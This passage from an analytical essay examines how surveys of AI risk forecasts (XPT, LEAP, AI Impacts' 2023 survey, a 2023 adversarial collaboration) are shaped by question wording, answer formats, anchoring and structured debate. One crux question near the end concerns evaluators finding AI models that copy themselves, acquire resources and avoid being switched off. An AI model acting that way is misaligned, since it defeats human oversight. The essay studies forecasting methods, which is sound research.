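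This widening probably means that the superforecasters disagree about timing as well as the overall level of risk. Some may think that nearly all the danger lies after 2050, while others think that it has already begun. If they differed only about the overall level, their answers for 2030 and 2100 would be about equally spread out on a logarithmic scale. Curves like Carla's and Erik's would not produce the widening, because the ratio between them hardly changes at near dates.

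Some participants answered exactly zero, which has no logarithm. Placing these answers at one in a quadrillion keeps them on the chart, but any other tiny number would do as well. Leaving them out when calculating the standard deviation probably makes the disagreement look smaller than it was. Zero is also ambiguous, since one person may consider the event impossible while another may be rounding down. In the 2023 researcher survey, the median probability of full automation of labor within ten years was 0%, so at least half of the respondents to that question gave zero. It seems unlikely that they all thought it impossible, and many were probably rounding on such a short questionnaire.

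A similar doubt applies to numbers such as 1 in 100 billion. A forecaster can reach them by multiplying the chances of clearing several hurdles. Five hurdles with a 1 in 100 chance each give 1 in 10 billion. But this calculation treats the hurdles as independent, and an AI system that could clear four of them would probably have a good chance at the fifth.

A forecaster also has to allow for being wrong. Someone who sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that their reasoning is badly mistaken, and who would put the risk at 1% in that case, must put the overall risk at 1 in 100,000 or more. A coherent forecaster's probability today also equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. So anyone who says 1 in 100 billion must think there is at most a one in a billion chance that future evidence will bring them to 1%. Few people would accept that if asked directly. Carla, who got one in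 a trillion by extending a simple assumption over two centuries, probably wouldn't endorse her number either.

So the exact size of the smallest answers probably reflects how people arrived at them more than what they believe. Still, not every low answer is a dismissal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. The sceptics finished with a median probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and many of them considered their figures worryingly high.

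### Matching averages

Two groups can also appear to agree when only their averages are reported. If five people give 45%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 55%, and another five give 5%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 95%, both groups have a mean and a median of 50%. Everyone in the first group thinks the outcome is about as likely as not, while four people in the second are nearly sure of the answer but split evenly on what it is.

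In 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave almost the same average answers about how much AI will matter by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, but people within each group disagreed about the most likely level. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 53% of the experts who had also answered in 2025 thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome, as did 43% of the superforecasters. The averages rose by less than half a level between the two surveys, but 15% of participants raised their own forecast by more than a whole level and 11% lowered theirs by as much.

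Two groups can give similar average forecasts on one question and still differ in their overall outlook. In LEAP's 2025 surveys, the public gave a 26% chance that panelists would describe AI progress by 2030 as "rapid", and experts gave 23%. But the public expected less progress than the experts did on 71% of the forecasts that Murphy and colleagues compared.

### Small and large effects

The evidence suggests that experts and superforecasters differ more about the greatest harms than about moderate ones, so forecasters don't always agree about extremes. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters gave similar medians, 62% and 70%, for a mid-sized AI disaster by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and both medians were 50%. The two groups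 gave similar answers to these questions even though percentages leave the most room for disagreement in the middle of the scale. In XPT, however, specialists and superforecasters disagreed about human extinction, the greatest harm.

The comparison is imperfect because the two projects were about four years apart and used different panels, and XPT closed a month before the release of ChatGPT. Still, moderate harms are plausibly easier to agree on, since cyberattacks and failures of critical infrastructure happen regularly and forecasters can start from a record of past events. There is no such record for human extinction, so they have to rely on theory. In the 2023 project, the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future.

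Sceptics and concerned participants in that project also gave similar probabilities for some outcomes and very different ones for another. Sceptics gave a 90% probability, and concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They gave 30% and 40% for a severe harm from AI within the next thousand years. But they gave 0.12% and 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

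A cumulative probability need not reach 30% or 40%, even over a thousand years, so the longer period alone does not explain the thousand-year figures. Part of the agreement may come from a change in the question. The thousand-year outcomes included major population decline and very low well-being as well as extinction, so more outcomes counted towards the sceptics' probability. The groups also differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

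### When agreement at the extremes is informative

Agreement means more when people reach it for independent reasons. Many of the LEAP experts who gave AI a high chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 cited the same January 2025 claim by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one. Forecasts that rest on the same claim provide little more evidence together than one of them would alone. The 90% and 88% forecasts for powerful AI by 2100 are harder to dismiss because they came from two camps that disagreed about most of what would follow. These forecasts also rule out the possibility that the camps disagreed about catastrophe because the sceptics doubted AI would become very capable this century.

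The agreement should also hold when the question changes. In XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. The organisers later asked participants about AGI again, this time defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave this 13% by 2070, a lower probability despite the extra twenty years. More people answered the later survey, which may partly explain the difference, but the definition probably matters too. Agreement on either question would therefore not establish agreement about "AGI" in general. Adamczewski notes that some readers of the 2023 researcher survey may prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" for this sort of reason.

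Even solid agreement is useful only if it rules out something that would change a decision. The XPT groups' medians for AGI by 2100 were all about 75% or higher, so an agency with century-long responsibilities has good reason not to rely on a plan that works only if AGI never arrives. Agreement about the year 2200 would change almost no one's budget. When the stakes are very large, two probabilities that both look like zero can still support different choices. XPT's medians for human extinction caused by AI by 2030 were 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among AI experts. Both round to 0.0%, but in a world of eight billion people the first implies 8,000 expected deaths and the second 1.6 million.

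## How question wording and answer format change the numbers

Forecasts differ partly because researchers ask for them in different ways. Two people with identical beliefs may give different numbers if one has to name a year and the other a probability. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question and comparing the groups' answers. When the groups are large, most of the optimists are unlikely to end up in one group by chance, so a big difference in the answers probably comes from the difference between the versions.

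### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) randomly assigned the answer format for all its questions about timing. Half of the researchers gave the probability that something would happen by a given year (the fixed-years format). For HLMI, the dates were 10, 20 and 40 years away. The other half gave the year by which something would have a given probability of having happened (the fixed-probabilities format). They named years for 10%, 50% and 90%.

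Grace and colleagues found that people gave later dates for HLMI when asked for its probability by fixed years than when asked for the years at which it would reach fixed probabilities. The fixed-years group reached 50% at 34 years (2057, counting from 2023), and the fixed-probabilities group at 17 years (2040). Consistent people would express the same belief in both formats. If they thought HLMI was as likely as not within 20 years, they would write "50%" beside 20 years in one and "20 years" beside 50% in the other. The survey's well-known date of 2047 blends the two groups, and it would have been about ten years later if everyone had received the fixed-years format, or seven years earlier with fixed probabilities. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

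One possible cause is that the fixed-probabilities format requires answers that assume HLMI will eventually arrive. A respondent who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI is impossible cannot truthfully name a year by which it is 90% likely. They might write an enormous number, but they might also write an ordinary one and move their years for the two lower probabilities earlier to fit before it. In the fixed-years format, the same person can keep every probability at or below 70%.

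The numbers printed in the question may also act as hints. Respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 years can decide that all three are too soon and write three small percentages. Those who see 10%, 50% and 90% have to give a date for each, and many may start from the near future. People may also find it easy to doubt that something extraordinary will happen by a stated date, but harder to stay doubtful while picturing when it will happen. The survey can't separate these explanations.

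Nobody in the fixed-years group named a 50% date, so Grace and colleagues estimated it from fitted curves. The curve fitting probably contributed little to how late that date was, since the median probability in the group's raw answers reached 50% only at 40 years.

A later survey on a different subject did not find the effect. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, such as seeing or feeling pain. Some respondents gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100, and others gave the years when the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The team fitted a distribution to each person's answers, and the medians of those distributions did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.88, where the usual threshold for significance is below 0.05).

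The two formats still gave different results for the end of the century. Among AI researchers, the median year for a 90% chance was 2100, but those who gave a probability for 2100 had a median of only 70%. Dreksler and colleagues point out that respondents who named years could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early. The statistical test compared the middles of people's forecasts, so it could have missed a difference at the late end. The list of dates also extended much further than the 40 years in the HLMI question, which may have made high probabilities feel more natural. So we can't assume that every fixed-years survey gives dates twice as far away as the other format would have.

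Nobody can yet say which format gives the more accurate date for HLMI. For everyday quantities, there is some evidence about which format better identifies good forecasters. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In one format, participants divided 100% among fixed ranges of values. In the other, they gave the values that matched fixed probabilities from 5% to 95%. Accuracy in the first survey predicted accuracy in the fifth better when the probabilities were fixed (a correlation of 0.58) than when the ranges were fixed (0.26).

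That makes the fixed-probabilities format more useful for identifying skilled forecasters, but it doesn't show that the format produces more accurate forecasts, because the team scored the two formats by different rules. Some participants also misunderstood the fixed-probabilities format and gave values that fell as the probability rose, which is like giving a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060 and a 75% chance by 2045.

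Format matters less in comparisons between surveys that used the same mix of formats. The later of the two HLMI dates in 2023 was 34 years away, which was still nearer than the combined date from 2022, at 37 years away. The surveyed researchers' shift towards earlier dates therefore appears whichever 2023 format is compared with the combined 2022 date.

### Every task or every occupation

The same survey produced a much larger gap between two descriptions of what looks like one event. Researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI, which covers every task, by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor, which covers every occupation, by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, but the researchers' date for it was 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

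Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the reason for the gap. If respondents understood both questions to be about the same event, the whole gap would be an effect of wording. But the questions also differed in their assumptions and in what respondents were asked first. Only those who answered about HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who answered about full automation first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they already had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question.

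The assumption about disruption probably explains only a small part of the gap. A forecaster might see a constant yearly chance of HLMI, with a median of 2047, 24 years away, if nothing disrupts science. If this forecaster also sees a 20% chance that a disaster will prevent HLMI altogether, the overall probability reaches 50% when the probability without disruption reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That happens after 34 years, which moves the median by only ten years. Moving it to 2116 would take about a 46% chance of permanent disruption.

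Some respondents may also believe that an occupation is more than its tasks. A surgeon decides what to do next, takes over when something unexpected happens and coordinates with a team. One can call each of these a task, but a researcher filling in a 16-minute questionnaire may think of tasks as short, well-defined exercises. If so, respondents took the two questions to be about different achievements, and the gap partly reflects their different expectations for each.

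An experiment could separate these causes by asking half of the HLMI respondents to think about the same occupations first. If their dates moved most of the way to 2116, the preceding questions would be responsible. If the dates hardly moved, the difference between "task" and "occupation" would be the likelier cause.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date by a third method, asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they began working in it. At the same pace, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This is weak support for the earlier date, because a researcher's own area is only part of what HLMI requires and the pace of progress may change.

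AI researchers in the same survey expected machines to overtake humans in 2047 or in 2116, depending on how the question was worded. A planner who sees only one of these dates will miss the disagreement, so both belong in any summary of the survey, along with the wording that produced each.

### Three wordings for extinction

Changes in wording do not always move the answers so much. The 2023 survey asked about extinction in three ways, and between 655 and 1,321 people answered each version. AI Impacts gives these results:

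| Cause of extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The highest median is only twice the lowest, but the median was higher for the question about losing control of AI than for the one about AI advances in general. Losing control is one way AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Respondents who read about loss of control probably had a specific story to picture, and a specific story can seem more likely than the general category it belongs to. The 100-year limit had little effect, perhaps because most people who expect such a disaster expect it within a century.

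Medians also exaggerate or hide small changes when people answer in round numbers. If 49% of a group say 10% or more and everyone else says 5% or less, the median is 5%. If just over half say 10% or more, the median jumps to 10%. Across the survey's questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%. The median may therefore have doubled because of a fairly small shift in opinion.

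Moderate changes to the description of the event made little difference to this group's answers. Because all three versions asked for a percentage, they provide no evidence about the effect of changing the answer scale.

### Percentages and chances of "1 in X"

The organisers of XPT tried a change of scale on members of the public. They surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to a post by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, and asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the missing number in a "1 in X" chance. This time they first saw ten examples of known probabilities. The XPT report gives the following medians:

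| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The figure of 1 in 30 million is for extinction caused by AI alone, though some later accounts give it as the figure for extinction from any cause. With a world population of eight billion, a 5% chance of extinction implies 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance implies about 530. A government could not base a budget on a median that changes this much with the way the question is asked.

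This comparison, often described as percentages against odds, changed at least two things at once, the unit and the set of examples. Someone who thinks in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest reasonable answer, while "1 in" brings to mind lotteries, where chances of one in many millions are normal. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Both median answers were slightly lower than the last of these probabilities, so respondents may have looked for the rarest event listed and chosen a slightly lower probability.

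The follow-up may also have made people think harder, since they were considering the subject a second time. The "1 in X" format is also easy to misread. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take 1 in 700 to be a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A few people could have written a large X to express a large risk, but it seems unlikely that enough did so to explain the result.

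A fuller experiment would need four groups, so that people answered in either percentages or "1 in X", with or without the examples. The examples could also appear in either unit, with the chance for lightning written as 0.0003%. If the unit matters most, "1 in X" answers should stay low even without examples. Percentages should fall after people read the lightning and presidency examples if the examples matter most.

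The organisers tried the second method only on the public. Most of XPT's experts had already thought about these risks, and its superforecasters were practised with probabilities, so their answers would probably have changed less. But even an effect one-quarter as large on a logarithmic scale would change an answer by a factor of about 30. That is more than the difference between XPT's AI experts and superforecasters, whose median probabilities of extinction caused by AI by 2100 differ by a factor of eight.

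After the tournament, a post by Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute described how the institute hoped to improve forecasts of very unlikely events. People tend to ignore tiny probabilities in ordinary life but exaggerate them when asked about them, so asking can change the answer. The institute proposed to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves when they judge such events, and to test their accuracy in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. It was also testing new ways of asking, and suggested trying questions about whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, the risk of a lightning strike.

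Morris explains that this matters for policy because, if nobody can tell whether a forecaster means 0.001% or 0.000001%, a cautious regulator may treat the second as the first and so act on a risk a thousand times larger than the one stated. Better ways of asking could show whether that much caution is necessary. Comparisons would avoid the choice between percentages and "1 in X", but the organisers would still have to choose which risks to compare, and the public's answers in the XPT experiment suggest that this choice could matter.

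### Predicting a panel's verdict

Even when the format is clear, people may answer a different question from the one asked. In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. In a panel-prediction question like this one, respondents forecast what a future panel will say about the world, not what the world will be like. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid".

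When Murphy and colleagues first released their report on 10 November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario, but they hadn't asked experts for that probability. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, titotal (2025) distinguishes three easily confused quantities: the probability that progress will be rapid, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who will choose it.

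Suppose Farah gives rapid progress a 23% chance but doesn't fully trust the panel. If progress is rapid, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will mostly say so. If it isn't, she thinks there is still a 20% chance that the panel will mostly call it rapid. The panel can then reach that verdict correctly or by mistake:

23% × 90% + 77% × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% ≈ 36%

Farah thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, but her honest answer is 36% when asked whether the panel will judge progress to be rapid. The panel's possible mistakes raise her answer because she thinks progress probably won't be rapid, so the panel is more likely to mistake slower progress for rapid progress than the reverse. Even if she thought the panel had only a 10% chance of error in either case, she would answer 28%.

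The calculation also works in reverse. If Greg has the same view of the panel and says there is a 23% chance that it will mostly choose "rapid", his own probability of rapid progress is only about 4%, because a 20% chance of a mistaken verdict already accounts for most of his answer. A reader who took the 23% as his probability of rapid progress would overestimate it by a factor of more than five.

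LEAP asked about the third quantity, which is a share of panelists, not a probability. Suppose Farah expects 90% of the panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. She must give one number, and the best one depends on how the organisers score it. LEAP used squared errors, so her best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two possibilities, which is again 36%. If the organisers used absolute errors, she should give the median possibility, 20%.

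A predicted share also doesn't show how sure a person is. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard compares this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Few panelists probably made such calculations during a long survey. The descriptions of the three scenarios ran to several pages, and one superforecaster later admitted to misreading the question. Others probably misread it too, since even the report's text and footnotes described the question in different ways. Some of the answers behind the 23% may be probabilities of rapid progress and others may be predictions about the panel, and correcting the report's wording can't show which are which.

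The institute corrected the wording, and by 2 December 2025 its report stated that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It also defended asking about a panel. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count how panelists vote, so the organisers can score the forecasts and pay for accuracy. Karger also argued that a group's verdict deserves more trust than an individual's. A panelist who will call any future "rapid" can still give a useful forecast of what the other panelists will say.

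In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue more broadly for having forecasters predict one another's judgments on matters that are hard to score objectively, such as long-range scenarios. One version, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Without such a method, there is often no reward for accuracy, and people may answer carelessly or use the question to make a point.

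But a scoreable question can only partly replace a direct one. Two people can both expect half the panel to choose "rapid", one because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and the other because they think the panelists choose at random. titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding scoreable questions about how the panel will vote. The organisers would then learn what people believe about AI and could also reward accuracy. The mistake affected one of the 18 questions in the report, and forecasts of things like electricity use don't depend on a panel's opinion.

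LEAP's 2026 forecast for AGI depends on a panel's judgment. The median forecast is an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This figure is a probability, so the question avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, but the panel could recognise AGI late or declare it too early. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary also describes the target in two ways. The main text requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile, while a footnote refers to top human performance, which is a higher standard.

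### Numbers and scenarios that respondents see first

Forecasters often read other people's numbers before they give their own. This can lead to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, even when it should have little influence. The examples in XPT's public survey may have anchored respondents' answers. The tournament's own participants saw a more direct anchor, because their background material on AI listed earlier estimates of the risk.

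Of these seven estimates, four were 5%, one was 10%, one was a range from 0 to 10%, and one was 0.05%. The AI experts' final median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, not far from the most common estimate on the list. Someone who privately thought the risk was 40%, or one in a million, might have felt pressure to move closer to the listed estimates.

The resemblance between the experts' forecasts and the listed earlier estimates is weak evidence of anchoring. Superforecasters had access to the same material, but their final median was 0.38%, so access to the list did not bring everyone close to 5%. Experts may already have held views similar to those of the people on the list. About 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and several of the earlier estimates came from people close to that movement. Earlier estimates can also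 be informative, so moving towards them may be sensible. To measure anchoring, the organisers would have had to withhold the list from a random half of the participants.

LEAP's question about working hours included a different kind of anchor, a baseline that was later revised. Panelists read that generative AI assisted about 2% of US working hours in late 2024. Newer research puts the range at 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times the old baseline but only a little over four times the new one. An expert who reached 18% by expecting a ninefold increase would have said about 37% if given the new baseline, while one who started from how many jobs AI could plausibly help with might not have changed the forecast at all. We can't tell from the published answers how many experts reasoned in each way.

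A scenario can anchor respondents even if it contains no forecast. Bouchard originally objected that the slow scenario in LEAP's question about rapid progress already assumed a great deal. It included AI that could handle about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less had no lower option. The label "slow" might also have led them to regard that much progress as the minimum.

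One of LEAP's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could choose "slow". The author added that some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened, which suggests that it didn't look ambitious to everyone. Both replies address whether panelists could express their views, but not whether the three descriptions changed those views. Only a comparison with a different set of scenarios could test that.

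### Checking what an answer means

Interviews can easily catch some of these problems before a survey begins. AI Impacts refined its new questions for 2023 through several rounds of interviews, in which computer science graduate students and others talked through the wording. Similar interviews about LEAP's scenarios could have asked people to explain in their own words what their 23% meant. Anyone who described it as the probability of rapid progress would have revealed the confusion in time to fix it.

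Using more than one format helps if researchers publish the results separately. A reader who sees 2040, 2057 and the combined 2047 learns that the way a question is asked can move the date by 17 years. The confidence interval around the combined date doesn't include that uncertainty, because it covers only the error from surveying a sample of researchers. A survey that uses a single format can report a small margin of error even though another format would have produced a very different answer.

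Researchers can also check each person's answers for consistency. AI Impacts kept every respondent in one format to avoid confusion, so it could compare groups but could not ask individuals to explain a contradiction. A longer study could assign the first format at random and add a question in the other format at the end. Suppose someone names 2040 as the 50% year for HLMI and later gives a 30% chance of HLMI by 2043. These answers contradict each other, because the chance of HLMI by 2043 can't be lower than the chance by 2040. The researcher could ask the person which answer to change, and still use the first answers to compare the formats.

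For very small risks, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving the same number in several forms, such as a percentage and a count out of 100. A survey could also do this by responding to an answer of 5% for human extinction with "5 in 100, or 1 in 20" and asking whether the person wants to revise it. For an answer of 1 in 15 million, it could display 0.000007%. If many people revised their answers, the researchers would know that the original medians depended heavily on the format. In November 2025, one of LEAP's authors said the panel was running its own tests of question framing, with results to follow.

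## Whether structured debate between forecasters reduces disagreement

Forecasters who answer the same carefully worded question can still disagree widely, possibly because they know different things. An AI researcher may have seen results that a superforecaster hasn't, while the superforecaster may know more about how often predictions of disaster have failed. If that is the main reason, sharing what they know should bring their forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice for AI risk, first in the large XPT tournament and then in a smaller project that tried to fix XPT's weaknesses.

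### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Morris counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though some accounts swap the two figures. The experts included AI researchers, people with a background in synthetic biology and people who study existential risk in general. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained them in writing, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers paid bonuses for explanations that persuaded others.

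Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope behind this design, which was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce good predictions that both groups accepted. On AI, their final medians were still far apart:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

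Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds even among the most active participants.

XPT may not have been a fair test of debate, however. Participants who commented on the announcement described teams of about a dozen people, mostly anonymous, who wrote hasty notes and waited more than a week for replies. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The discussion also had to cover 59 questions. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction from AI and had too little time to absorb them.

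### Paying people to predict one another

Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. They scored better the closer these predictions were to the groups' actual answers. The reasoning is that if a group is careful and well informed, the best way to guess its answer is to think carefully about the question.

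The method fails if the whole group shares an error. Suppose every member of a panel trusts the same faulty study and puts a risk at 1%, when the evidence, read correctly, supports 10%. Someone who spotted the flaw would still earn the most by predicting that the panel will say 1%, and would earn no more than those who missed it.

The participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among AI experts, the top fifth by this measure gave a median probability of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts. If people who predict opinions well also predict events well, the lower forecasts deserve more weight.

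But the same pattern could appear even if nobody had any special insight, because people often assume that others think as they do. If a group's median forecast is 1%, someone who assumes that everyone agrees with them will predict the median perfectly if they believe 1% and badly if they believe 30%, whatever the true risk is. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. They also found that superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them knew from earlier work, and were no better than experts at predicting the experts. The result is therefore good evidence that worried participants misjudged how many people shared their worry, but only weak evidence about AI.

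### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The 2023 project that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out exactly where they differ and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), followed.

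The team chose participants who strongly disagreed. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the team expected them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Such a group can show whether debate brings opponents' views closer, but not how opinion is distributed among experts.

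Participants worked for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's position. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

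The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This is a much more extreme event than the AI catastrophe in XPT. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned participants' median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end.

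Even this small change may not have come from the debate. GPT-4 had just been released, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI. The project had no comparison group that made the same forecasts without debating, which would have helped separate the effect of the debate from that of outside events.

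Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and each camp's summary of the other's arguments largely matched what the other camp wrote. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said there was no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours. However, nobody has tried that, and a person can summarise an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing.

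### The search for questions that would change minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Most of these questions had to resolve by 2030. They and the project team came up with about 250 ideas, and the team collected quick forecasts on 33 of them.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an ideal crux with an invented example. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, with Alice giving it a 1% chance and Bob 44%. By 2030 they would know whether the growth had happened, which would resolve almost all of their disagreement.

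The participants found nothing close to that. The best question they found was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
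|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To estimate the gap after 2030, the team needed one probability for the finding itself, and used a compromise of about 22% between Blake's figure and Yael's. The expected gap is then 22% × 30.3 + 78% × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is one point smaller than today's. (Rosenberg and colleagues give a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5%, probably because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

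If the evaluators find these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before. They can expect to converge only because the finding is unlikely and Yael would worry less if 2030 passed without it. Their views would shift in the same direction, Yael's much further, so they wouldn't meet in the middle.

The calculation also shows why good cruxes are hard to find. People whose probabilities are coherent don't expect new evidence to move them on average, so if Blake and Yael gave the finding the same probability, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points. A crux like this one closes a gap only to the extent that people disagree about whether the near-term event will happen, as Alice and Bob do, but most of the disagreement between the two camps was about what would happen after 2030.

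Some questions would widen the gap. One was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers (who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. The median concerned participant's forecast would drop from 25% to 6% if this happened and rise if it didn't. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts either way. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, so each camp would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted.

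Participants also disagreed about what some events would imply about the risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that global economic growth would exceed 15% in at least one year by 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was on the way. Such growth would therefore reduce the two camps' disagreement about growth but might not bring them closer on risk.

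### Agreement about later and less extreme harms

The camps' similar probabilities for a severe harm from AI, not only extinction, within a thousand years (40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics) conceal a difference in timing:

| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

(Each figure is the median for a separate question, so the columns need not add up to the overall probabilities.)

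The two groups' probabilities for before 2100 differ less than fivefold here, compared with more than a hundredfold for existential catastrophe. This is partly because the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, since many people live in remote places. But that can't fully explain the difference, because the median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

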